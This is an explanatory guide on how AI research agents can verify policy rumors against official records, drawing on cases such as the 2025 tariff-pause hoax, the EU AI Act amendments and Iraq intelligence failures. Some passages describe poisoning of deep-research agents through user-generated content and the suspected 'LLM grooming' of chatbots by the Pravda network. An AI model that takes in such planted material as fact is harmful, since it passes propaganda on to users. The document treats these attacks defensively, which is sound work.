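# How AI Research Agents Should Handle Unverified Policy Rumors

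## Policy rumors and the official records that settle them

A policy rumor is a circulating claim, not confirmed by an official record, about what a government or regulator has done, is doing or will do. An official record is a document or recorded statement through which the responsible body itself acts or speaks, such as a signed order, a published rule or a full transcript. Policy rumors reach the public through leaked drafts, anonymous briefings and headlines that outlets copy from one another. Research agents are AI systems that search, read and take notes over many steps, then write a report or send an alert, and they encounter these rumors whenever someone assigns them to follow news and regulation. An agent can err by reporting a rumor as fact, or by ignoring a well-supported report until the official journal prints the rule, when a warning is much less useful.

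A US executive order on artificial intelligence is a typical case. On November 19, 2025, Reuters saw a draft order that would challenge state AI laws through lawsuits and by withholding federal funds. Reuters (2025) attributed its story, *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws*, to the draft itself. A White House official replied that talk of potential executive orders was speculation until officially announced, which neither confirmed nor denied the story. The public had no official record to check the story against for almost three weeks.

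### Leaks, trial balloons, forecasts and disinformation

Whether a claim is a rumor depends on the evidence for it. Some rumors are true, and many people who spread them are honest.

A leak is an unauthorized release of information, and the information may or may not be reliable. If a leaked draft is genuine, the claim that a draft exists is well supported, but the claim that the president will sign it is still a rumor.

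A trial balloon is a plan that officials deliberately make public to test reactions, so they can drop it easily if the reactions are bad. Outsiders can seldom tell it from a leak. Tech Policy Press, a site that covers technology and democracy, wrote that the Trump administration was gauging reaction to its draft order. Civil society groups were already issuing statements against the order at the time. If that reading is right, the administration was using publicity to help it decide, and the outcome was still partly open when the first reports appeared.

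A rumor, unlike a forecast, implies that something has already happened inside government. A forecaster who expects an order by the end of the year is reasoning from public facts and doesn't claim inside knowledge. But someone who repeats that "the president will sign on Friday" implies that a person in government has already made the decision or talked about it. An agent can look for evidence of that before Friday.

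Disinformation is a falsehood that somebody spreads knowingly. A rumor may start as disinformation and then spread through people who believe it. Since motives usually emerge last, "unconfirmed" is the safer label at the start.

### Where a rumor enters an agent's work

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds that research agents with different designs are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Monitoring work can be divided into five steps: search, read, take notes, combine and report. An unconfirmed claim can go unchecked at each step.

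*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes a minimal design in which a search returns only a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and the agent must make a separate call to fetch the page. Headlines often present events as settled before they are. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone parts of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) covered the proposal under the headline *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, which presented the delay as settled, seven months before the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers voted on it. The story's first sentence correctly used the word "proposed", but an agent that read only the headline would have recorded the delay as a decision.

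Opening the page helps, but not always. Twelve days before the proposal, Reuters (2025) relayed a Financial Times report under the headline *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, but wrote in the first sentence that the Commission was "proposing" a pause. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats retrieval and the integration of evidence as separate stages because fetching bad content and accepting it as true are different failures. An agent can therefore fetch a rumor without harm if it records it as a rumor.

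Three research systems that *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes, STORM, Co-STORM and Omni-Think, store interim findings and past searches locally and draw on them for the final report. Because a note is shorter than the page it summarizes, it can easily drop a phrase like "according to a draft seen by Reuters". The omission also affects later searches, because, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* points out, what an agent has already read determines its later queries. If a note reads "Trump order overrides state AI laws", the agent is likely to search for the order's effects on companies when it should be checking whether Trump has signed it.

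*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a system in which several reader agents extract information, an aggregator merges their extracts into short interim reports, and a writer produces the final text. Every piece of evidence carries an identifier computed from the page's address, so each claim can be traced to its source. This protects well against lost citations but only weakly against rumors, because an address doesn't show whether the claim was confirmed, and two articles that copy the same story receive separate identifiers.

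The agent reaches the outside world only through its finished report, which other agents and decision processes may read directly, along with human readers. If the report states a rumor without its qualifications, someone else can use that rumor as a source.

### The stages of a policy and the record for each

A policy is under discussion while officials weigh options, and drafted once a text exists. It is announced when the responsible body publicly states what it intends to do or makes a formal proposal. It is adopted or signed when whoever has the power to decide approves it. It is then published in an official journal, and it is in force when it takes legal effect.

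The most important journals for settling policy rumors are the Federal Register and the Official Journal of the European Union. The National Archives' *The Federal Register* describes the Register, which appears every federal working day, as the official journal of the US government. The EU's Official Journal appears from Monday to Friday, and EUR-Lex's *Access the Official Journal* explains that only the electronic edition has had legal effect since July 2013. Congress.gov, the Library of Congress's legislative site, has the texts of US bills.

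| Stage | United States: record and usual delay | European Union: record and usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under discussion | An official's statement on the record; often none | A Commission spokesperson's statement; often none |
| Drafted | Usually none while the draft is internal | Usually none before the formal proposal |
| Announced | The president's or agency's own statement, same day; for a bill, its text on Congress.gov, from a day or two (House) to five business days or more (Senate) | The Commission's proposal, a numbered "COM" document, often the same day |
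| Adopted or signed | The signed order on the White House website, ahead of the Federal Register; for votes in Congress, the Congressional Record, by about 10 a.m. the next day | Parliament's adopted text and the Council's voting result, both dated the day of the vote |
| Published | Federal Register: typically several days after signature for an executive order, often weeks for an agency rule | Official Journal: about three and a half weeks after the final vote for the 2026 AI Act amendments |
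| In force | The effective date in the published text | The entry-into-force article in the published text; some duties may apply much later |

The Federal Register's *Presidential Documents* puts the delay between an executive order's signature and its publication at one day or more, and typically several, because the White House cannot deliver an order before the president has signed it. The page directs readers to the White House website for recent orders. The Office of the Federal Register's *Frequently Asked Questions for OFR* states that every document goes on public inspection at least one business day before it appears in print. Agency rules take longer. A Cato Institute study from about a decade ago found an average of just under 17 days between approval and publication, and 45.9 days at the Environmental Protection Agency. An agency may post a rule on its own website in the meantime.

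The Library of Congress' *A Trove of Information* (2021) gives the figures for bills and notes that waits are longer when a bill is very large or when many arrive at once. So for a week or so, a senator can truthfully describe a bill that nobody can find on Congress.gov, although a committee's website may already have the text.

The AI Act amendments show how far apart the later stages can be. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the formal proposal, is dated November 19, 2025, and a stamp shows that the Austrian parliament received it that day. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the Council's adoption on June 29. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was signed on July 8, published on July 24, and took effect on July 27, the third day after publication.

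The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release on the June vote, called it the "final green light". It was the last vote, but the old deadline of August 2, 2026 for high-risk AI systems remained the law for another four weeks. Nor did the new rules for those systems begin in July: they apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. (The press release also lists the Commission's proposal under November 17, two days before the date on the proposal itself, which is a small reason to prefer the document by which a body acts to the same government's summary of it.)

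### Why policy rumors are harder than ordinary facts

A policy rumor often concerns an intention, which can change before somebody reads the report, whereas an answer usually exists when an agent looks up the population of a city or the date of a treaty.

The US order to preempt state AI laws changed course twice within a month, and each report about it may have been accurate when it appeared. On November 20, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws* that, according to Politico's sources, Trump might sign "as soon as Friday". That Friday, Reuters (2025) cited two sources in *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* as saying the White House had put the draft on hold. On December 8, Trump announced on Truth Social that he planned to sign that week, as Bloomberg Law (2025) noted in *Trump AI Preemption Order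 to Threaten Boldest State Law Efforts*. He signed the order on December 11.

Official statements of intention also go out of date. In July 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier dismissed talk of delaying the AI Act, saying "There is no pause" (Reuters, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). By November 7, he was telling Fortune (2025) that the Commission was still considering a delay to targeted parts of the law and had made no formal decision. An agent that used the July denial to dismiss the November reports would have relied on a genuine but outdated official record.

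Often there is no official record to find, for several possible reasons. The Federal Register's staff must keep documents confidential until they go on public inspection. Some publicized orders never reach the Office of the Federal Register. The office lists common reasons for this, including that the president did not sign an order the White House had publicized, or signed something other than an executive order. Federal law also exempts orders that bind only federal agencies from mandatory publication.

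It follows that "is considering", "has drafted" and "has signed" are three claims that need three kinds of proof.

A claim that an institution "is considering" something needs a statement on the record or a witness in a position to know. If the witness is anonymous, much depends on the source grade, a rating of how far to trust a source. Regnier's November statement established that the Commission was considering a delay, but it was not evidence that the Commission had chosen one.

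To verify that someone "has drafted" an order, an agent needs the text and some reason to think it authentic. Here the evidence was good, because FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, also viewed the six-page draft and noted that it was marked "deliberative" and "predecisional". But a draft is evidence only of its own wording on the day someone saw it, and this one changed. It was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" and included a complaint about California's AI disclosure law. The final text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a milder title and doesn't mention California, but it keeps the task force to sue states and the threat to broadband funds. An agent that had summarized the draft as though it were the order would have got the main provisions right and some of the details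 wrong.

To confirm a claim that a president has signed an executive order, an agent needs the signed document. An anonymous source may be right that the president signed an order yesterday, but the government normally publishes the text within days, so the agent can check for it.

### Later truth and justification at the time

A claim can come true even if the evidence did not justify stating it. Suppose an agent had written on November 20, 2025 that Trump "will sign" an order against state AI laws. He signed one three weeks later, but the agent would have been right by luck. The evidence on November 20 was a predecisional draft and unnamed sources, and by the next evening the plan was on hold. Similarly, in April 2025, a false report of a pause in US tariffs came two days before a real pause.

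An agent that reported in July 2025 that the Commission had ruled out a pause was relying on the Commission's own statement, and the November proposal did not make that report wrong. Scoring agents by outcomes alone would penalize such a report and reward an unsupported claim that happened to come true. An agent tuned on those scores could well begin presenting drafts as decisions.

The test also applies when an agent leaves a rumor out. On November 20, an agent could have written that a draft order existed, that Reuters had seen it, and that the White House had not confirmed any plan to sign it. The evidence supported all three claims. If a user had asked for early warning of federal action on state AI laws, leaving them out because an official had called the matter speculation would have been an error, even if Trump had never signed the order.

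## How an unconfirmed report comes to look confirmed

On April 7, 2025, a false report about US tariffs passed from an obscure social media account to Reuters in eight minutes. President Trump had announced steep tariffs on most trading partners five days earlier, and share prices had been falling since. Most of the people who passed it on seem to have believed the report.

### The tariff rumor of April 7, 2025

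At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, Brian Kilmeade of Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. According to Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, Hassett began with "Yeah, you know" and then said that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". The Washington Examiner thought the "yeah" probably just acknowledged the question. That seems right, but somebody half listening could have heard a yes.

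More than an hour and a half later, at 10:09, the stock market began to climb. At 10:11 an anonymous X account called Hammer Capital, which had roughly a thousand followers, wrote that Hassett had said "Trump is considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for all countries except ...". CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reports that the first cheers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange came at about 10:12. A minute later an account named "Walter Bloomberg" posted the same words with a siren emoji. That account, which had about 850,000 followers, often copies Bloomberg's headlines but has no connection to Bloomberg News.

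Meanwhile, anchors on CNBC, a financial news channel, were trying to explain the rally live. At about 10:15 Carl Quintanilla said "I think we can go with this headline" and read it out, adding the word "apparently". David Faber said they were still trying to find out where it came from. Less than a minute later, CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner without either caveat. At 10:19 Reuters sent an alert that cited CNBC.

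At 10:33 CNBC's Washington correspondent, Eamon Javers, reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had called the story "fake news", and by 10:38 a White House account on X had rejected it too. Reuters updated its stories but did not formally withdraw the alert until 12:28 p.m.

NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* cites Dow Jones Market Data's figure that US stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Reuters cannot have caused the swing in those ten minutes, because its alert came a minute later, but the alert gave people a respectable source to cite for the claim afterward. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* says the S&P 500 swung 8% within about half an hour and ended the day down 0.2%.

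Some journalists were more careful with the same information. At 10:14 the market news site ForexLive, now called investingLive, told readers to be very careful with the headline. Its article *A report says Hassett says Trump mulling 90-day pause on tariffs* (2025) pointed out that people were citing CNBC as the source, when CNBC had only said that others were reporting it. According to Tani's *How Bloomberg — and ‘Bloomberg’ — drove markets and headlines* (2025), Bloomberg's own newsroom ran nothing.

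### The missing origin

Published accounts disagree about the order of events. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, begins with the Walter Bloomberg post and puts the White House denial an hour later. Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump*, writes that the post cited Reuters, and CNN reported that the account claimed to have first seen the news there. The account posted six minutes before Reuters' 10:19 alert, so Reuters can't have been its source if that alert was Reuters' first report.

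Hammer Capital's owner gave a similar account, telling NBC News that the post was a reaction to headlines on CNBC and Reuters. As proof, the owner offered a Reuters headline that had appeared nine minutes after the post. The owner also said publicly that "trading desks" had been sending the headline around since 10:09. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline circulated, but the bank searched its email and found no evidence that the note was authentic. Opanasenko reports in *FT: Anonymous account in X caused chaos in financial markets* that the Financial Times found nothing earlier than the 10:11 post.

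The rise in share prices at 10:09 supports the trading-desk story only weakly, because prices were already recovering from their early lows. Nobody has established who first turned Hassett's answer into a headline, or whether that person misheard the answer or made the headline up.

### What made the claim convincing

Hassett did give a television interview that morning, and he was asked about a 90-day pause. A quick check would have found that a senior official had discussed the subject on air. Such a partial check can make a false claim look more credible, and only the recording or a full transcript could show that Hassett had not said the words attributed to him.

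The claim also lost its attribution as it spread. The posts on X named Hassett but gave no link, date or program. CNBC's anchors voiced their doubts aloud, but the banner then left those doubts out, as often happens when people rewrite a story. Reuters named its source, but that source had no evidence of its own. A reader at 10:20 saw the claim from two established newsrooms, though both reports traced back to one unsourced sentence.

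Several people treated the market's movement as evidence. According to Czopek, the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that its operators had found a 10:12 post from another market account and judged it credible "given the market movement". CNBC took up the headline because it explained the rally. But a price shows only what traders believe. If they are buying because of a rumor, the resulting rise in price cannot confirm it. A research agent that consults prediction markets or lists of trending topics could easily make the same mistake.

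Then the outlets began to cite one another, which Tani calls an "ouroboros of aggregation", after the snake that eats its own tail. Both X accounts later named Reuters as their source, which made the citations circular. An agent that read those claims the next day without comparing timestamps could have concluded that the rumor began with a respected news agency.

### The real pause two days later

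Shortly after 1 p.m. on April 9, Trump used Truth Social, his social media platform, to announce a 90-day tariff pause. The official record is the executive order he signed that day, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025), which the Federal Register published on April 15. The order suspended the country-specific tariffs until July 9, left a 10% rate in place for those countries, and raised the rate for China from 84% to 125%.

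The Daily Dot's *News aggregator Walter Bloomberg goes from villain to visionary* declared the account "officially vindicated". The rumor did get both the length of the pause and the exception for China right. The length is easy to explain, since a prominent hedge fund manager had already suggested a 90-day pause, and Kilmeade's question was about that suggestion. The exception is harder to explain, though China was the obvious country to leave out.

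The rumor contained two claims. The first, that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause, was false on April 7, and nothing Trump did later could make it true. The evidence is mixed on the second, that Trump was in fact considering one. *Flip flop* (Sherman, 2025) gives the sequence of statements. On April 7 Trump told a reporter "we're not looking at that". On April 8 Leavitt said she had just spoken to him and that a delay was not his mindset. On April 9 Trump said he had been thinking about a pause "over the last few days" and that it had come together early that morning. If his account is accurate, he may well have been considering a pause while his staff were denying it.

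Nobody has shown that the accounts that spread the rumor knew anything about Trump's thinking, so they were at best right by luck. People who read the denials as proof that no pause was coming were mistaken.

### Circular reporting in the case for the Iraq war

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but all rest on one origin. It lasted less than half an hour in the tariff case but more than a year in US intelligence on Iraq. In 2005 the Silberman-Robb Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported how this happened in the Iraq case.

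In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium from Niger* dates the CIA's first two reports on the subject to October 15, 2001 and February 5, 2002, and notes that the service was widely reported to be Italian. One report offered the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The details were consistent across the reports and with 1999 reporting about an Iraqi ambassador's planned visit to Niger. The CIA eventually concluded that the reports were based on forged documents.

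Analysts had a chance to discover this in October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave the documents to the US embassy in Rome. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon raised serious doubts about them. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months, and in January 2003 they were still citing reports of uranium purchases in Africa without mentioning the doubts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. They had forged signatures and wrong titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The CIA recalled its three reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

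The Energy Department's experts rightly rejected the main evidence for a revived Iraqi nuclear program, a purchase of aluminum tubes. Yet the department still agreed that Iraq was reviving the program, partly because of the Niger reports. Its agreement rested in part on the same forgeries, but to an outsider it looked like independent confirmation from a skeptical agency.

President Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government in his January 2003 State of the Union address, and this part of the story may not have been circular. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence, and the Butler review, an official British inquiry, accepted this in 2004. Two reports that agree can have separate origins even if one of them rests on a forgery.

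In its *Niger Conclusions* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that until October 2002, analysts could reasonably assess that Iraq "may have been seeking" uranium from Africa. The error was to keep repeating the reports after the underlying documents were available and somebody had questioned them.

The intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories to multiple sources, but one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. The CIA had no direct control over Curveball and later judged that he had fabricated his account. In May 2002, the Defense Department's human intelligence service had issued a notice that one of the other three was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using the report again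 by July. An agent can make the same mistake if it stores a correction in one note and leaves the original claim unchanged in another.

The commission also faulted the daily briefings for senior officials, which repeated questionable data and so made the case look stronger than it was. Rereading its own summaries can mislead an agent in the same way, because a claim it has read ten times may still come from a single source.

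### Measuring how false news spreads

These cases were spectacular, which is why investigators reconstructed them. The standard reference for a broader picture is *The spread of true and false news online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in *Science* in 2018. They took stories that at least one of six fact-checking organizations had rated and traced them through Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The data covered about 126,000 cascades, which are unbroken chains of retweets starting from one post, and about 3 million people who took part in them.

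False stories spread farther and faster than true ones. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories were still 70% more likely to be retweeted after the researchers controlled for the age, activity and follower numbers of the accounts involved. The difference was largest for political news. Removing automated accounts left the main results unchanged, so the researchers attributed the difference to human choices. They suggested that novelty was part of the reason, because the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen.

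The findings are easy to overextend. Fact-checkers choose stories that are already contested and prominent, so "true news" in this study means true stories that somebody thought worth checking, not ordinary reporting. A routine announcement in the Federal Register would almost never qualify. The researchers tried to address this by having students rate a second sample of about 13,000 cascades that the fact-checking organizations had not selected, and they found a similar pattern. Still, the data come from one platform, end years before X began selling verification badges, and record sharing rather than belief.

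Vosoughi and his colleagues had also reported that false stories spread in a different shape from true ones, through longer chains of people. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories seem to have been more contagious, but not to have spread by a different mechanism. An agent therefore can't tell a false rumor from a true one by the pattern of its sharing.

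The 70% figure also doesn't give the probability that a particular rumor is false. The study does support the more modest rule that wide and rapid sharing should not raise an agent's confidence in a claim. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR after the tariff episode that corrections "lag far behind" rumors, partly because the original source of a claim is often hard to find. The White House's denial within about 25 minutes was quick by that standard.

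### Websites that may be written for AI systems

Laundering happens when a weak claim gains apparent authority as more reputable outlets or systems repeat it. CNBC and Reuters did this by accident, but it can also be deliberate. The Pravda network is the most debated suspected attempt to do it through AI. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages, and few people read them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the articles were meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for large language models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

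The material could reach an agent through the model's training data or through a search that returns one of the sites. More trusted sites can pass it on too. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding about 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia, in 44 languages.

How much this affects chatbots is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim three times: once neutrally, once with a leading question, and once as someone trying to produce propaganda would. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and gave no substantive answer in the rest. In 56 answers, they linked to the network's articles.

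Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found much less in an audit that the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published in August 2025. They questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except poor sources, and saw little evidence that anyone had successfully groomed the models.

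The two audits conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. NewsGuard selected claims that it knew the network had pushed, and a third of its prompts were hostile by design, so 33% is not the error rate that an ordinary user would meet. The 5% comes from a small set of prompts and says little about obscure subjects. Work by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organization, suggests that wording accounts for some of the gap. In October 2025 it reported on 300 questions that it had put to four chatbots in five languages. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers overall, but in only a little over a tenth of the answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of those to malicious ones. (A chatbot can of course cite such a source in order to rebut it.)

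On this evidence, data voids explain more than grooming does. Agents that follow policy rumors are still at risk, because a new rumor usually starts in a data void, when no official record exists and careful newsrooms may still be making calls. A network that publishes thousands of pages a day can fill the search results during those hours, whether or not its owners had AI systems in mind. If an agent finds a dozen pages about a supposed decree but none from an outlet with reporters in the relevant capital, it should treat the decree as unconfirmed and search again later.

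## Stating the claim and checking the official record

An agent must know which official record would settle a rumor before it can look for that record, and headlines seldom give enough detail to tell. The agent should therefore start by rewriting the rumor as a claim that a document could prove or disprove. The claim should state who acted, on which act or bill, in which jurisdiction, and by what date, as well as what stage the act or bill has reached and who the source is.

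### One headline, five claims

One example is *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), a one-line item from Newsquawk, a news service for financial traders. Newsquawk reported that the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill about the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with the AI company Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. It attributed this to "sources" who had spoken to Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet.

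| Part of the claim | In the headline | In the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Three named senators | The same three; Anthropic is an outside party with no vote |
| Which act | "a bill" | No number or title; a bill on the risks of advanced AI |
| Stage | "close to proposing" | Under negotiation, not introduced |
| Jurisdiction | Not stated | United States, federal, Senate |
| By what date | None | Not introduced when the headline appeared; no deadline given |
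| Source | "sources told Punchbowl" | Unnamed people, number unknown, through Punchbowl, then Newsquawk |

The line still contains at least five claims: the senators were working on a joint bill, they were close to introducing it, Anthropic disagreed with something in it, the agreement is on hold, and the disagreement is the reason. Each could be true while the next is false. An agent could quickly find support for the first, because Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who said the same three senators were working on a bill. Only people close to the talks could support the last, and they may have reasons to blame Anthropic. If the agent stores the line as a single claim, it may well find Gold's report and mark all five as confirmed.

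Professionals get even the seemingly trivial "who" and "which act" entries wrong. The European Outdoor Group wrote in *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* that the "European Council" had adopted the AI Act amendments on June 29, 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) used the same name for the body that votes on such laws. The Council of the EU, where ministers vote, had adopted the amendments. The European Council is the meeting of national leaders and doesn't pass laws. An agent that searched the European Council's documents would have found no vote and might have doubted a true report.

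Addleshaw Goddard distinguished between two packages with almost the same name. The Digital Omnibus on AI had just passed, while the Digital Omnibus, which would amend data protection and cybersecurity laws, was still in the legislative process. The claim "EU adopts Digital Omnibus" was therefore true only of the AI package.

### Where to look first

An agent should first check where the responsible body normally publishes its acts, which varies from body to body. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, posts its decisions on exchange rules on its own website and then in the Federal Register. According to the SEC (2024), these decisions first become public on the website, and the agency's social media posts only publicize what is already there. President Trump, by contrast, announced the tariff pause of April 2025 on Truth Social, six days before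 the Federal Register published the order.

An agent that expected the White House to follow the SEC's practice would have dismissed a real announcement. Before a rumor arrives, an agent should therefore write a short note of where each body it follows first publishes its official actions.

A recording is better evidence of a spoken statement than a news report. The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) has video and a transcript. Reuters quoted the spokesperson as saying that the AI Act's "provisions" had begun to apply in February. The transcript has "prohibitions", which makes better sense because the Act's bans took effect that month. But the transcript garbles other passages, so the agent should check the video if a claim depends on one word.

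### Authentic, current and final

Official documents usually have reference numbers that an agent can match across institutions. For example, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act has the procedure number 2025/0359, which also appears on the Austrian parliament's copy and on the text that the European Parliament adopted seven months later. Anyone can put a real number on a false page, but altering the copies on several institutions' websites would be much harder. Looking up the number on the institution's own site is safer than following a link from the report that made the claim.

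A leaked document has no registry entry, so the best evidence that it is authentic is an acknowledgment from its supposed author. Without one, an agent can compare the names, titles and dates in the text with known facts, which is how inspectors exposed the Niger forgeries.

An authentic text may also be out of date. The European Parliament attached a note to its June 2026 text on the AI Act amendments, stating that the text replaced amendments adopted on March 26. An agent that found the March text first could quote superseded wording from an official source. For published laws, EUR-Lex gives a status line, which reads "In force" for the European Union's amending regulation.

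The word "final" in the full reference of the Commission's proposal, "COM(2025) 836 final", can mislead. It means that the Commission had finished its text, but Parliament and the Council had yet to vote on it. Headlines announced the delay before those votes, though the articles often listed the remaining steps, sometimes near the end. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) has a passage headed "The next hurdle", which warns that adoption might not be easy. After negotiators reached a provisional deal the next year, the Society for Computers and Law explained in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* that both institutions still had to adopt it formally. An agent should look for such passages before it records what stage a proposal has reached.

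### When a missing record counts against a claim

Finding no record is evidence against a claim only if the agent would expect to have found one by now if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability that, if the claim were true, the record would already be public and the agent's search would find it. If the claim is false, the search will almost certainly find no such record. The likelihood ratio of an empty search (its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false) is therefore about 1 − *p*.

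If a search would have a 95% chance of finding a record of the claim if it were true, finding nothing cuts the odds on the claim to a twentieth of what they were. If that chance is only 10%, finding nothing hardly changes the odds. For an executive order supposedly signed yesterday, the chance of finding a record is low in the Federal Register and much higher on the White House website. For a claim that officials have drafted an order, there is almost no chance of finding a record however long the agent waits, because governments rarely publish internal drafts.

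In June 2026, an empty search of Congress.gov would have been badly misleading about a real proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that they wanted feedback before introducing it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, pointed out that the draft had not been formally introduced, so Congress.gov would have had no entry for it. But the text was public, and Obernolte and Trahan had published an op-ed about it.

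Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill that grew out of this draft arrived in July as the FRONTIER Act. An agent still searching for the old title could have missed its official record even after it existed.

An agent should note which site it searched, when, and with what terms. It should write "No entry on Congress.gov under this title as of June 10," which somebody can check again later, rather than "No such bill exists," which may be false.

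### An authentic draft that was about to change

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of models.

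Anthropic soon confirmed that the draft was real. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, published a statement, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Cimino described the draft as the company's policy ideas put into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. This is about the strongest authentication a leak can get. But Cimino wrote that "a version" had reached the press, so other versions may exist, and an agent should record which one it has read.

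Cimino then announced that Anthropic would update the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. An agent that reported on October 16 that Anthropic wanted to override state laws on outside evaluation would have described the draft correctly but would have needed to revise its account within days. Cimino conceded that there was room for discussion on the damage thresholds and the court procedure, but promised no new text. So the headline "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill" reflects a firm commitment on only one part of the draft, the wording on state laws.

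The leak supported the claim that Anthropic had circulated a draft with these terms, but not the claim that Congress was considering such a bill, because nothing in it showed that any member had agreed to introduce one. A report can stay within this evidence by naming the version and its date, as in "the draft that Politico published on October 16 would let the government block a model only through a federal court". Waiting for a final text would also have been a mistake, because critics responded to the leaked draft within days, while Anthropic was still willing to change it, and a user who wanted to influence the bill needed to know about it then.

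The Commission's plan to amend the AI Act also changed after a leak. In *AI Act changes*, the law firm Slaughter and May compared the versions and found that the published proposal gave companies less relief from the Act's transparency rules than the leaked draft would have.

### A false announcement from a real account

On January 9, 2024, people in the cryptocurrency industry were watching the SEC's accounts for a decision on exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin (Fortune, 2024). At 4:11 p.m. Eastern time, a post on the agency's X account falsely announced that it had approved them. An intruder had used a SIM swap, a fraud on the phone carrier, to take over the phone number linked to the account, and had then reset the password. The account lacked a second login check because SEC staff had asked X to turn it off the previous July. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell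 by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*.

According to the SEC's timeline, staff denied the approval at 4:26 from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. For the next sixteen minutes, two official accounts contradicted each other, and a reader could not tell from the posts on X alone which one to believe. At 4:42, staff posted a warning on the hacked account itself. The intruder may still have been able to post there, since staff believe the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30.

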